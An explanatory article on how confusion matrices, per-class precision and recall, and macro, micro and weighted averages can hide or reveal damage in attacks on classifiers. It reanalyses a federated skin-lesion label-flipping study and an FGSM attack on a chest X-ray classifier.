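# Per-class precision, recall and accuracy in reports of attacks on classifiers

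## Confusion matrix, precision, recall and their averages

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It may sort photographs by the animal in them, chest scans by diagnosis, or network connections into normal traffic and several kinds of intrusion. Most classifiers learn to do this from labelled examples. A poisoning attack alters this training data, so the model is faulty before anyone uses it. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, for instance by overlaying an image with a pattern too faint for a person to notice.

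Papers on attacks on classifiers often give the damage as one number, usually the fall in accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right. Clean accuracy is measured without any attack, either on unperturbed inputs or for a model trained on unpoisoned data. Accuracy under attack is measured on the same test set with the attack in place, and it is called robust accuracy when the attack may perturb each input only within a stated limit. The other common number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker reaches their goal. An ASR means little unless the paper states both the goal and which inputs it counts.

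When a classifier's accuracy falls from 91.5% to 80%, it may have become somewhat worse at everything, or it may now give the same answer to every input. Readers need figures for each class to tell which has happened. These figures are simple, but authors disagree about what to call them, which axis of the confusion matrix shows the true classes, and what to do when a formula divides by zero. These disagreements can change a score more than many attacks do.

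### The confusion matrix

The confusion matrix is a table of counts with true classes as rows and predicted classes as columns. The cell in row i and column j, written mᵢⱼ, holds the number of test inputs of class i that the classifier assigned to class j. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal. Row i adds up to nᵢ, the number of test inputs in class i, which is called the support of the class. Column j adds up to pⱼ, the number of times the classifier predicted j. Each of the N test inputs is counted in exactly one cell, and as long as the test set stays the same, an attack can only move inputs along their row.

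In this invented example, a classifier assigns each of 1,000 test inputs to one of three classes, A, B and C. Each entry lists how many inputs the classifier assigned to A, B and C, in that order.

| True class (support) | Clean | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (800) | 760, 30, 10 | 800, 0, 0 | 664, 86, 50 |
| B (150) | 24, 120, 6 | 150, 0, 0 | 30, 105, 15 |
| C (50) | 10, 5, 35 | 50, 0, 0 | 12, 7, 31 |
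| Predictions of each class | 794, 155, 51 | 1000, 0, 0 | 706, 198, 96 |

Without an attack, the classifier gets 760 + 120 + 35 = 915 inputs right, an accuracy of 91.5%. Attack 1 causes a collapse, meaning that the classifier assigns nearly all inputs to one class or very few. The dominant class, which receives most of the misclassified inputs, is A. After attack 2 the classifier also makes 200 errors, but they are spread across the classes, with 42 inputs misclassified as A, 93 as B and 65 as C. Accuracy is 80.0% after either attack, so a paper that reported only accuracy would not show the difference between them.

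The 80.0% accuracy after both attacks equals the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common class. After attack 1, the classifier does exactly that. After attack 2, it still tells the classes apart most of the time, and its accuracy matches the baseline by coincidence. An accuracy at or near the majority baseline is therefore a good reason to ask for the confusion matrix, but it does not prove a collapse. A collapse can also produce a different accuracy. A completely collapsed classifier predicts the same class for every input, so its accuracy equals that class's share of the test set. If attack 1 had sent everything to C, accuracy would have been 5%.

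Before computing anything from a published confusion matrix, a reader should check whether its rows hold true or predicted classes. *Metrics and scoring*, the user guide of the widely used Python machine learning library scikit-learn, puts true classes in rows and cautions that Wikipedia and other references may not. *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (Opitz and Burst, 2019) and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) put predicted classes in rows. Misreading the axes swaps precision and recall for every class. The matrix of attack 1 would then appear to describe a test set with 1,000 A inputs, 80% of them correctly recognised. Comparing the row sums with the known class sizes catches the mistake.

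Many papers print confusion matrices with proportions instead of counts. scikit-learn can divide each cell by its row total, its column total or the grand total. Dividing by row totals puts each class's recall on the diagonal. A reader who has the supports can recover the counts, up to rounding, by multiplying each row by its support. Without the supports, the reader can't calculate precision or accuracy from a row-normalized matrix.

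### Recall, precision and F1

For each class i:

recall = mᵢᵢ / nᵢ

precision = mᵢᵢ / pᵢ

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2mᵢᵢ / (nᵢ + pᵢ)

Recall is the share of a class's inputs that the classifier assigns to that class. Precision is the share of the inputs assigned to a class that actually belong to it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one, so a class with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.01 has an F1 of about 0.02.

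Class C shows why one needs both. On clean data its recall is 35/50 = 0.70 and its precision 35/51 = 0.69. Attack 2 lowers the recall only to 31/50 = 0.62. Its precision drops to 31/96 = 0.32, because 50 inputs of class A and 15 of class B now arrive in the C column. If C were a rare disease, the patients who have it would be nearly as likely to get the right diagnosis as before, while two of every three people given that diagnosis would not have it. (Precision also depends on the class shares of the test set, which recall does not.)

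With two classes, authors usually call one class positive and write the same formulas with four counts. Positive inputs are true positives (tp) if the classifier labels them correctly and false negatives (fn) if it doesn't. Negative inputs are true negatives (tn) if it labels them correctly and false positives (fp) if it doesn't. Precision is then tp/(tp + fp) and recall is tp/(tp + fn). With more classes, one can treat each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative.

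Doing so creates an ambiguity that matters in attack papers. "Per-class accuracy" usually means recall, but it sometimes means one-versus-rest accuracy, (tp + tn)/N, which also counts the inputs that the classifier correctly did not assign to the class. For a rare class, this figure can stay high even when the classifier recognises none of the class's inputs. On clean data, C has a one-versus-rest accuracy of 96.9%. After attack 1, when the classifier does not recognise a single C input, it is still 95.0%, since 950 inputs were not C and did not receive the label C. After attack 2 it is 91.6%, so by this measure attack 2 did more harm to C than attack 1, even though it left the class mostly intact.

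Averaging one-versus-rest accuracies over the classes does not help. Every misclassified input counts as two errors, a false negative for its true class and a false positive for the predicted class, so the average over k classes equals 1 − 2(1 − accuracy)/k. In the example, that is 86.7% after either attack. With ten classes, a classifier that is wrong half the time would have an average "per-class accuracy" of 90%. If the figure for the rarest class is close to 1 minus that class's share of the test set, it may well be one-versus-rest accuracy, which a reader can check by looking for a formula.

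Support matters because it fixes how finely anyone can measure recall. Treating inputs as independent draws, the standard error of a recall R measured on n inputs is √(R(1 − R)/n). For class A on clean data this is 0.8 percentage points, for class C 6.5 points. An eight-point difference in the recall of C between two separate test sets of this size would be weak evidence of anything. (Running both conditions on the same 50 inputs makes for a sharper comparison, provided the paper reports how many inputs changed their label.)

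Recall is close to meaningless with even fewer inputs. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) give the example of a test split with 18 cases, only one of them positive. A classifier can get 17 of the 18 right (94.4%), but recall for the positive class can only be 0 or 1. They ask authors to report absolute counts as well as percentages. They also point out that rows in a data set may not be independent. If a claim concerns new people, 600 recordings from 30 people are still only 30 independent units, so a support of several hundred can greatly overstate the evidence.

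### Accuracy is an average of recalls

Three averages are commonly used to summarize per-class results in a single score. The macro average is the unweighted mean of the class scores. The weighted average weights each class's score by its support. The micro average pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes, then applies the formula once.

Accuracy looks like something apart from all this, but it is one of these averages. Start from its definition, the sum of the diagonal over N, and multiply and divide each term by the support of its class:

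accuracy = Σᵢ mᵢᵢ / N = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) × (mᵢᵢ / nᵢ) = Σᵢ (test share of class i) × (recall of class i)

Weighted recall therefore equals accuracy, so reporting both adds no information. On clean data, both are 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.915.

The same identity splits a change in accuracy into one contribution per class, equal to the class's share of the test set times the change in its recall. Both attacks lower accuracy by 11.5 points. In attack 2, A contributes −9.6 points, B −1.5 and C −0.4. In attack 1, B contributes −12.0 and C −3.5, while A contributes +4.0 because its recall rises from 0.95 to 1. The gain on A, the dominant class, offsets part of the loss on B and C, which is one reason why a collapse onto a common class can look mild. If an attack makes the classifier miss every example of a class with 5% of the test set, accuracy falls by at most five points. For C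 it falls by 3.5, because the classifier already missed 30% of that class before the attack.

When each input has exactly one label, micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal accuracy, the number of correct predictions over N. This is because each error is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class, so the two totals are equal. According to scikit-learn, the average must include every class for this to hold. Authors sometimes leave out a background class such as "normal", and then a micro average gives information that accuracy does not. In the example, micro recall without class A is 155/200 = 0.78 on clean data, 0 after attack 1 and 136/200 = 0.68 after attack 2.

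Macro recall, which many authors call balanced accuracy, is the mean of the per-class recalls, not weighted by class size. In the example it is 0.82 on clean data, 0.33 after attack 1 and 0.72 after attack 2. Opitz explains it as the chance of a correct prediction on a random input from a randomly chosen class, or equivalently as the accuracy after rescaling every class to the same size. He also proves that any classifier that ignores its input scores 1/k on k classes, whatever its guesses and the class sizes. A classifier that has collapsed to predicting a single class therefore has the same macro recall whichever class it predicts, while its accuracy depends on that class's share of the test set. scikit-learn can rescale macro recall so that guessing scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, which changes the three values to 0.73, 0 and 0.58.

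If all supports are equal, every test share is 1/k and the sum above becomes the plain mean of the recalls, so macro recall equals accuracy. Reporting macro recall instead of accuracy on such a balanced test set therefore adds no information, though reporting the separate recalls can. With ten classes of equal size and an accuracy of 90%, all ten recalls may be 0.9, or nine may be 1 and the tenth 0, and macro recall is 0.9 in both cases. Opitz discusses a variant, the geometric mean of the recalls (the k-th root of their product), which is 0.9 in the first case and 0 in the second.

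Averages can hide large differences between classes in ordinary competitions too. Opitz re-examined a 2017 contest in classifying the sentiment of tweets, whose organisers ranked 37 systems by macro recall. One of the joint winners had a macro recall of 68.1%, with recalls of 87.8%, 51.4% and 65.2% on the three classes. The fifth-placed system had a macro recall of 66.9%, but its class recalls were closer together, at 69.8%, 64.0% and 66.8%, and it had the highest accuracy of the top eight. An average cannot determine which of these classifiers is better, because that depends on whether the user can accept missing nearly half of one class.

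The scores for the invented example, side by side:

| | Clean | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (= weighted recall = micro F1) | 0.915 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Recall of A, B, C | 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.83, 0.70, 0.62 |
| Precision of A, B, C | 0.96, 0.77, 0.69 | 0.80, 0/0, 0/0 | 0.94, 0.53, 0.32 |
| Macro recall | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Macro precision | 0.81 | 0.27, 0.80 or 0.93 | 0.60 |
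| Macro F1 (mean of class F1 scores) | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.82 |

Weighted F1 separates the two attacks only slightly, and a reader who saw only a drop from 0.92 to 0.71 would be unlikely to guess that the classifier had stopped predicting two of the three classes. The problem gets worse as the data become more imbalanced. If a classifier predicts only one class, with test share s, the other classes have an F1 of zero and weighted F1 is 2s²/(1 + s). For s = 0.80 this gives the 0.71 in the table. For s = 0.95 it gives 0.93, which many authors would consider a good result for a working model.

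Opitz notes that weighted F1 depends on class sizes, as accuracy does, and finds no clear reason to prefer it. He adds that it is not monotonic, since an additional error can sometimes raise the score. Weighted F1 can also fall outside the range between weighted precision and weighted recall. In a five-input example from scikit-learn, weighted F1 is 0.59, while weighted precision is 0.67 and weighted recall is 0.60.

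### A class that the classifier never predicts

After attack 1 the columns for B and C are empty because the classifier never predicts either class. The precision of both is therefore 0/0, which has no correct value. Software still has to return something, and the macro average depends on what it returns.

In scikit-learn's *precision_recall_fscore_support*, the function that computes these scores, the zero_division parameter sets how undefined precision is handled. By default, the function counts it as 0 and issues a warning. The user can instead choose 0 without the warning, 1, or "not a number"; the last option leaves the class out of the average. The release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) list no change to these options. The yardstick package for R instead removes classes without predictions from the average by default, according to a warning in its *class precision* output.

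The precision of A after attack 1 is 800/1000 = 0.80. Macro precision is 0.27 if the precisions of B and C are set to 0, 0.80 if they are left out, and 0.93 if they are set to 1. The clean value was 0.81. From the same predictions, an analyst using Python with default settings would therefore report that macro precision fell by two thirds, while one using R would report that it hardly changed. Setting the two precisions to 1 makes the attack appear to have improved the classifier. Attack 2 did far less damage to B and C, but its macro precision is 0.60 under all three rules, so it looks like the more harmful attack under two of them.

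Counting undefined values as 0 moves the score in the right direction, but a couple of predictions can reverse the effect. Suppose attack 1 had left one B input and one C input correctly labelled and sent all the others to A. B and C would each have one prediction, which is correct, and so a precision of 1. Macro precision would be 0.93 under every rule. Two inputs in a thousand would have raised it from 0.27, although the classifier would be as useless as before. The problem is macro precision itself, which does not reflect how rarely the classifier predicts a class. The column totals and recall both show that directly.

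F1 does not have this problem. Its denominator, nᵢ + pᵢ, includes the support, so a class with test inputs but no predictions has an F1 of 0. scikit-learn treats F1 as undefined only when a class has neither.

Recall is undefined only for a class without test inputs. This case can arise if an attack pushes inputs into a class that the model can predict but the test set lacks. By default, scikit-learn averages over every label that appears in the true classes or the predictions, so the attacked model's macro scores would be averaged over more classes than the clean model's. In an example from the scikit-learn guide, adding a fourth label that no input has lowers macro precision from 0.22 to 0.17 with the predictions unchanged. Fixing the list of classes in advance avoids the problem.

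### Two formulas with the name macro F1

Macro F1 is probably the most common summary score for classes of unequal size, and two different formulas go by that name. Opitz and Burst call them averaged F1 and F1 of averages:

averaged F1 = the mean over classes of 2PᵢRᵢ / (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

F1 of averages = 2P̄R̄ / (P̄ + R̄)

Pᵢ and Rᵢ are the precision and recall of class i, and P̄ and R̄ are macro precision and macro recall. Averaged F1 combines each class's precision with that class's recall. F1 of averages combines macro precision with macro recall, so high precision in one class can make up for low precision in another.

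Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than the mean of the per-class F1 scores, taking undefined values as 0. They also show that the gap between the two can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 with an even number of classes. With an odd number k, the limit is 0.5 − 1/(2k²), which is 0.44 for three classes. The gap is largest when half the classes have a precision near 1 and a recall near 0 and the other half have the reverse. Every class then has an F1 near 0, so the mean F1 is also near 0, but P̄, R̄ and their harmonic mean are all about 0.5.

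Their numerical example resembles the result of an attack. Class a has 100 inputs, all correctly classified. Class b has 10,100 inputs, of which the classifier assigns 10,000 to a and 100 to b. Accuracy and averaged F1 are both about 0.02, but F1 of averages is 0.505. If the two classes are of equal size and 5,000 errors run in each direction, both formulas give 0.02. F1 of averages is thus higher when the errors all run in one direction, as they do in an attack with a dominant class. The dominant class keeps a high recall and loses precision, while the classes whose inputs are misassigned to it lose recall and may keep their precision.

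On the invented data, the formulas agree on the clean model (0.81) and nearly agree on attack 2 (0.64 for averaged F1, 0.65 for F1 of averages). For the variant of attack 1 in which one B input and one C input are still classified correctly, averaged F1 is 0.31 and F1 of averages is 0.50. For attack 1 itself, both are 0.30, but only if undefined precision counts as 0. F1 of averages is computed from macro precision, so it rises to 0.47 if the undefined values are left out and to 0.49 if they are set to 1. Averaged F1 is 0.30 in all three cases.

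Opitz and Burst also tried both formulas on 1,000 random two-class data sets, split 95% to 5%, with a classifier that guessed at random. F1 of averages reached about 0.56 and averaged F1 about 0.41. The formulas did not always rank the classifiers in the same order (the rank correlation was 0.69). Opitz and Burst recommend averaged F1, which scikit-learn computes, and ask that authors at least state which formula they used.

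Opitz reviewed 42 papers in which the organisers of language-processing competitions described a classification task and its scoring. Macro F1 was the most frequent metric, but only 23.8% of the papers gave a formula for their metric. One competing team reported that it had trained and validated its system without knowing that the organisers were computing macro F1 from averaged precision and recall, rather than by averaging the per-class F1 scores. A reader of an attack paper can sometimes work out which formula was used by comparing the printed macro F1 with the harmonic mean of the printed macro precision and macro recall. This check is more useful on the results for the attacked model, because on a clean model with balanced errors the two formulas may well agree to the second decimal.

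## A skin-lesion classifier that had failed before the attack

In the invented example, the clean classifier worked and the attacks damaged it. *Histopathological Image Classification and Vulnerability Analysis using Federated Learning* (Vyas, Patra and Shukla, 2023) instead reports the poisoning of a classifier that already gave the same answer to about 95% of its test images. The experiment is a poor guide to how dangerous such attacks are now, because it dates from 2023 and its model is far weaker than others trained on the same data. It is still a useful example of reporting, because the paper includes per-class figures with supports, from which a reader can reconstruct most of what happened.

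### The experiment

The images come from HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler gathered them from a university department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, and sorted them into seven diagnoses (*The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, 2018). The classes are very unequal in size, with 6,705 images of melanocytic nevi (moles), 1,113 of melanoma (the deadliest type of skin cancer) and 115 of dermatofibroma (a benign growth).

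Vyas and colleagues used greyscale versions of the images, 28 by 28 pixels in size, and a small neural network with three layers of 200 units. They simulated ten hospitals training one model jointly (federated learning), each on its own images, with a server averaging the ten resulting models after every round. Nine hospitals were honest, and the tenth changed the labels on a percentage of its images, each to another class chosen at random. They raised this percentage from 2% to 20% in steps of two percentage points. For comparison, they trained the same network centrally, without separate hospitals.

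The attack poisoned only a small part of the training data. The test set has 2,003 images, so if the hospitals shared the other 8,012 equally, each had about 800. Flipping 14% of one hospital's labels would then mislabel about 112 images, or 1.4% of the training data.

### Seventeen images above the baseline

The paper gives a full report for the clean model and for the model trained with 14% of the tenth hospital's labels flipped. Each entry below lists precision, recall and F1, in that order. The last column was calculated from the other figures and is not in the paper.

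| Class | Support | Clean | 14% flipped | Correct images, clean → 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0 → 0 |
| 1 | 96 | 0.33, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 1 → 0 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.30, 0.08, 0.13 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 19 → 0 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0 → 0 |
| 4 | 1,327 | 0.69, 0.99, 0.81 | 0.66, 0.99, 0.80 | 1,308 → 1,318 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0 → 0 |
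| 6 | 222 | 0.57, 0.07, 0.13 | 0.75, 0.03, 0.05 | 16 → 6 |
| Macro average | | 0.27, 0.16, 0.16 | 0.20, 0.15, 0.12 | |
| Weighted average | | 0.57, 0.67, 0.57 | 0.52, 0.66, 0.53 | |
| All | 2,003 | | | 1,344 → 1,324 |

To see how the reconstruction works, take class 6 in the clean report. A recall of 0.07 on 222 images means 15 or 16 correct answers, and only 16 correct out of 28 predictions gives a precision of 0.57. Class 4 accounts for whatever remains of the total. (Rounding leaves a doubt of one image in the clean counts for classes 2 and 4.)

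Class 4 has 1,327 of the 2,003 test images, so always predicting class 4 would give an accuracy of 66.25%. The clean model's accuracy was 67.099%, or 1,344 images, which is 17 more than that baseline. It got 36 of the 676 images outside class 4 right. Its precision of 0.69 on class 4 implies that it assigned about 1,900 images to that class, so it was already predicting class 4 for nearly every image before the label-flipping attack.

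Macro recall supports the same conclusion without any reconstruction. A constant prediction over seven classes scores 1/7, or 0.143, while the clean model scored 0.16 and the poisoned one 0.15. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0, macro recall from the reconstructed counts is 0.025 for the clean model and 0.003 for the poisoned one. This is a good reason to report macro scores first on these data, as *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) does with balanced accuracy and macro F1, citing the imbalance of HAM10000.

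Vyas and colleagues warn that accuracy "can be misleading, especially when the classes are imbalanced", and they tell readers to look at each class separately. But they describe the precision of 0.69 and recall of 0.99 on class 4 as quite good, although a classifier that always answered "class 4" would have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1. Its F1 on that class would be 0.80 and its weighted F1 0.53, the same as the poisoned model's.

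The paper attributes the zeros for classes 0 and 5 to the small number of images. That can't be the whole explanation, because classes 2 and 6 each have more than 200 test images, and the model missed over 90% of the images in each. The tiny grey images and the simple network probably matter at least as much.

The paper also gives the wrong formula for accuracy. It uses the one-versus-rest version, which would have averaged 90.6% over the seven classes for the clean model. The reported 67.099% matches the class-wise recalls, so it must be ordinary accuracy.

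### What changed after the labels were flipped

With 14% of labels flipped, the model classified 1,324 images correctly, an accuracy of 66.101%. That is 20 fewer images than before the attack and three fewer than the majority baseline. The model lost 19 correct answers in class 2, ten in class 6 and its only one in class 1, but gained ten in class 4. Its correct answers outside class 4 fell from 36 to six, and it assigned about 99% of all images to class 4.

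A report could describe the same result as a loss of one percentage point of accuracy or as a loss of five sixths of the model's correct answers outside class 4. Both are accurate, but the second sounds far more alarming than 30 images warrant.

The paper lists the seven lesion types but doesn't match them to the class numbers, so a reader can't tell which diagnoses disappeared. Taking the numbering from another source isn't safe, because sources order the classes differently. *Improving Diagnostic Accuracy of Pigmented Skin Lesions With CNNs* (2025) lists the classes of DermaMNIST, a shrunken version of HAM10000, with melanoma fifth and nevi sixth. The 2018 challenge page of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) puts melanoma first and nevi second.

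The class sizes help identify the numbered classes. Only nevi are numerous enough to be class 4. Melanoma and benign keratosis have 1,113 and 1,099 images in the full collection, about 11% each, and the remaining classes are much smaller, so these two are almost certainly classes 2 and 6, in either order. Whichever is melanoma, the clean model recognised 7% or 8% of the melanomas, and the poisoned one recognised 3% or none. The clean model was therefore already useless for diagnosis before the attack, since it missed more than nine in ten melanomas.

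### Ten flip rates with one run each

Vyas and colleagues report accuracy for every flip rate. Converted into correctly classified test images, their figures are:

| Labels flipped | 0% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1,344 | 1,343 | 1,344 | 1,334 | 1,334 | 1,329 | 1,325 | 1,324 | 1,323 | 1,340 | 1,347 |
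| Central training | 1,352 | 1,350 | 1,345 | 1,343 | 1,342 | 1,338 | 1,330 | 1,330 | 1,328 | 1,345 | 1,348 |

The abstract describes "a noticeable decrease in accuracy" as the percentage of flipped labels increases. The conclusion makes the weaker claim that accuracy decreased in most cases. In joint training, accuracy was lower than the clean value at eight of the ten flip rates, unchanged at 4% and higher at 20%, where it reached 67.249%. The largest loss was 21 images. The three decimals make the accuracies look more precise than they are, because one image changes accuracy by 0.05 percentage points.

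The decline between the 2% and 16% settings supports the authors' account, because it is orderly and appears in both rows, and unrelated random fluctuations would rarely line up like this. But between 16% and 18%, the jointly trained model regains 17 images, nearly as many as it had lost at 14%, and the centrally trained one also regains 17. If flipped labels caused the decline, it is hard to see why flipping more of them would undo it, and the authors don't explain this. Perhaps both setups used the same altered labels, or the last two settings differed in some other way. In either case, the second row would not independently confirm the first.

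For the central model, the table gives a clean accuracy of 67.499%, but the text gives 67.099%. The class-wise report fits the text better. The table's figure implies 1,352 correct images, in which case precision on class 4 would have to round to 0.69, but the report has 0.68. The meaning of "14% flipped" is also unclear when there are no separate hospitals. If it means 14% of all labels, the central model was trained on ten times as many wrong labels and lost about as much accuracy, which would be evidence against the damage simply growing with the number of wrong labels.

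Repeating the training runs would help most. Two networks trained on identical data usually end up somewhat different, because their starting weights and the order of the examples are random. With one run per setting, nobody can tell how much of a 20-image loss comes from this randomness. A larger test set would measure the difference between two trained models more precisely, but it would not show whether two models trained on the same clean labels would differ as much.

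The experiment shows only that, for this model in these runs, flipping up to a fifth of one hospital's labels never changed accuracy by more than 21 images in 2,003. It doesn't show whether joint training on skin lesions is vulnerable to label flipping, because there was hardly anything left to damage. Predicting class 4 for every image would have lowered this model's accuracy by 17 images, compared with about 476 images, or almost 24 points, for a model with 90% recall on every class. An attack could still have hurt the weak model badly by making it misclassify class 4 images, but recall on that class rose.

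### Reports that start from a working model

Much better models for these images exist, including jointly trained ones. *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, a review, lists accuracies of roughly 87% to 90% for joint training on HAM10000. *FedSwin-LHTP* describes a method for reducing the resources such training needs and reports class-wise results over five runs. With ten clients, recall is at least 90% for every class and macro recall is 91.5%. Even dermatofibroma has a recall of 90.2%, so a model can learn to detect it despite its rarity, although its precision of 54.3% means that nearly half of the images given this diagnosis show something else. The training penalises errors on some classes more than on others, a common remedy for class imbalance.

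Weighted recall, which equals accuracy, has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across those five runs. If Vyas and colleagues' model varied as much, the difference between two clean runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a drop of 1.0 points would be unremarkable. This is only a rough estimate, because the two models are very different.

A poisoning study that began with such a model and printed the class-wise table before and after the attack would be much more informative. A recent skin-lesion study, *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (Gerhart and Iyangar, 2025), comes close. Gerhart and Iyangar trained a larger network on five lesion classes from another ISIC collection and poisoned it with Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters training images. They compare clean and poisoned precision and recall for each class, which is the right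 comparison. But they present the results as bar charts without printing the values or the number of test images in each class, so a reader can't convert the bars into image counts or check the clean model against its majority baseline.

The most informative per-class figures come from a study without an attacker. *Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests training methods on ISIC 2019 after corrupting 40% of the labels. (The ISIC 2019 training data include the HAM10000 images, according to Steppan and Hanke's *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021).) One method, Co-Teaching, trains two networks that each select low-error examples for the other, because wrongly labelled examples tend to have large errors. It reached a recall of 82.5% on nevi and 83.9% on basal cell carcinoma, but 13.2% on actinic keratosis and 0% on dermatofibroma,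 vascular lesions and squamous cell carcinoma.

The corruption was asymmetric, meaning that it moved labels from particular classes to particular others, such as from dermatofibroma to benign keratosis. According to the paper, this raised the errors on classes that were already rare, and Co-Teaching then discarded their examples as suspect until hardly any were left to learn from. On BloodMNIST, a more balanced set of blood-cell images, the same method kept a balanced accuracy of 94.1% under the same kind of noise. The paper takes this as confirmation that imbalance is necessary for the failure, but blood cells differ from skin lesions in other ways too, so the evidence is only suggestive. The zeros are still much easier to interpret than those in the 2023 experiment, because the classifier plainly could recognise other lesions.

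*Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study from outside medicine, helps in judging whether so few flipped labels should be expected to do much. Malicious participants in joint training relabelled images of circles as donuts, which had little effect unless they relabelled most of the circles in the training data. The paper reports how often the model mistakes circles for donuts without any attack, and states that one image accounts for 0.2 points of attack success rate and 0.02 points of accuracy. The comparison is inexact because Vyas and colleagues flipped labels at random and used different images, but at a flip rate of 14% they would have relabelled only about 1.4% of each class.

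## Chest scans and ImageNet images misclassified into a few classes

The skin-lesion model already gave nearly every image the same diagnosis, so flipping labels could hardly make it worse. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) reports an attack on a working classifier, which sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal with 89.3% accuracy on clean images. The paper gives each class's recall before and after the attack and two cells of the confusion matrix under attack, from which a reader can work out most of the other cells.

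Gabriel and Yusuf took DenseNet121, a standard image network already trained on everyday photographs, and trained it further on 200 X-rays per class. They tested it on 50 X-rays per class, 150 in all, from a public collection of 85,318. Their attack, the Fast Gradient Method, is a simple form of evasion. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the classifier's error, then shifts the pixel that way by a small amount ε. This requires access to the model's internals. The weakest attack they tried, with ε = 0.021, changes no pixel by more than 2.1% of the intensity range, which they describe as invisible to the human eye.

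### Rebuilding the confusion matrices

On clean images, the recalls of 100%, 90% and 78% mean 50, 45 and 39 correct answers. Dividing these by the reported precisions of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.95 gives 56, 53 and 41 predictions, which add up to 150, the number of images. With three classes, the diagonal and the row and column totals don't determine the rest of the confusion matrix without one more cell. Here the classifier got all 50 COVID-19 images right, so the other two cells in that row must be 0.

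Under attack, recall is 72% for COVID-19, 70% for other pneumonia and 42% for normal images, or 36, 35 and 21 correct answers. The classifier labelled 13 COVID-19 images and 24 normal images as other pneumonia. That leaves one COVID-19 image labelled normal and five normal images labelled COVID-19. The figures don't show how the 15 misclassified images of other pneumonia split between the COVID-19 and normal labels, so x stands for the number labelled COVID-19. Each entry below lists values in the order COVID-19, other pneumonia, normal.

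| True class (support) | Clean | Attacked, ε = 0.021 |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 (50) | 50, 0, 0 | 36, 13, 1 |
| Other pneumonia (50) | 3, 45, 2 | x, 35, 15 − x |
| Normal (50) | 3, 8, 39 | 5, 24, 21 |
| Predictions of each class | 56, 53, 41 | 41 + x, 72, 37 − x |
| Precision | 0.89, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.64 to 0.88, 0.49, 0.57 to 0.95 |

The attacked model classifies 92 of the 150 images correctly, or 61.3%. Gabriel and Yusuf give this figure when they compare defences, but their abstract gives 62.0%, which would be 93 images. Only 61.3% is consistent with the per-class recalls.

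### Recall for the losses, precision for the destination

After the attack, the classifier has nearly the same recall for COVID-19 (36 of 50 images) and other pneumonia (35 of 50). But its precision is lower for other pneumonia, which the recalls alone don't show. Only 35 of its 72 diagnoses of other pneumonia (49%) are right, compared with at least 64% of its COVID-19 diagnoses, whatever the value of x.

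An attack that moves inputs from some classes into another lowers the recall of the classes that lose inputs and the precision of the class that receives them. Precision can also fall when a class loses correct predictions while receiving no more inputs from other classes, so a report should also check whether the classifier predicts the class more often after the attack. Here that is true only of "other pneumonia", whose predictions rose from 53 to 72. The classifier predicted COVID-19 at most 56 times, the same as before, and normal at most 37 times, down from 41.

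Other pneumonia is therefore the dominant class, with 37 of the 58 errors. This is far from a collapse, since the classifier still uses all three labels. The dominant class also lost ten correct answers of its own, whereas its recall would rise in a collapse. None of this could be seen from macro precision, which is between 0.64 and 0.69, depending on x, slightly higher than the accuracy.

The 49% also depends on the test set having equal numbers of each class. In a clinic where 80% of the scans were normal and each disease made up 10%, the same recalls and error rates would give a precision of 41% for other pneumonia without the attack and 15% with it. (On the other hand, 72 predictions are few. The 95% confidence interval for 35 out of 72 runs from about 37% to 60%, so on new images from the same source slightly more than half of these diagnoses might be right.)

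Gabriel and Yusuf consider the loss on normal images the most alarming result, and describe the 42% recall on these images as approaching random chance for three classes. But the chance level for a class's recall is the share of all inputs that the classifier gives that label, which need not be a third. A classifier that assigned "normal" at random, as often as this one does, would have a recall between 15% and 25% on normal images. The attacked model is still well above that, and has mainly changed by labeling fewer images normal.

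With stronger attacks, accuracy falls to 34.7% at ε = 0.3, which Gabriel and Yusuf call indistinguishable from random performance. If the three classes were equal in size, a classifier that gave every image the same diagnosis would also score close to this, at exactly 33.3%. One of the defences, blurring the attacked images before classification, lowered accuracy from 61.3% to 34.7%, and Gabriel and Yusuf conclude that blurring destroys the fine texture the classifier relies on. They may be right, but the classifier may also have given almost all blurred images the same diagnosis. Gabriel and Yusuf state in their methods section that they computed per-class accuracy for each defence, but they report only the overall figures in their results.

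### One perturbation for most images

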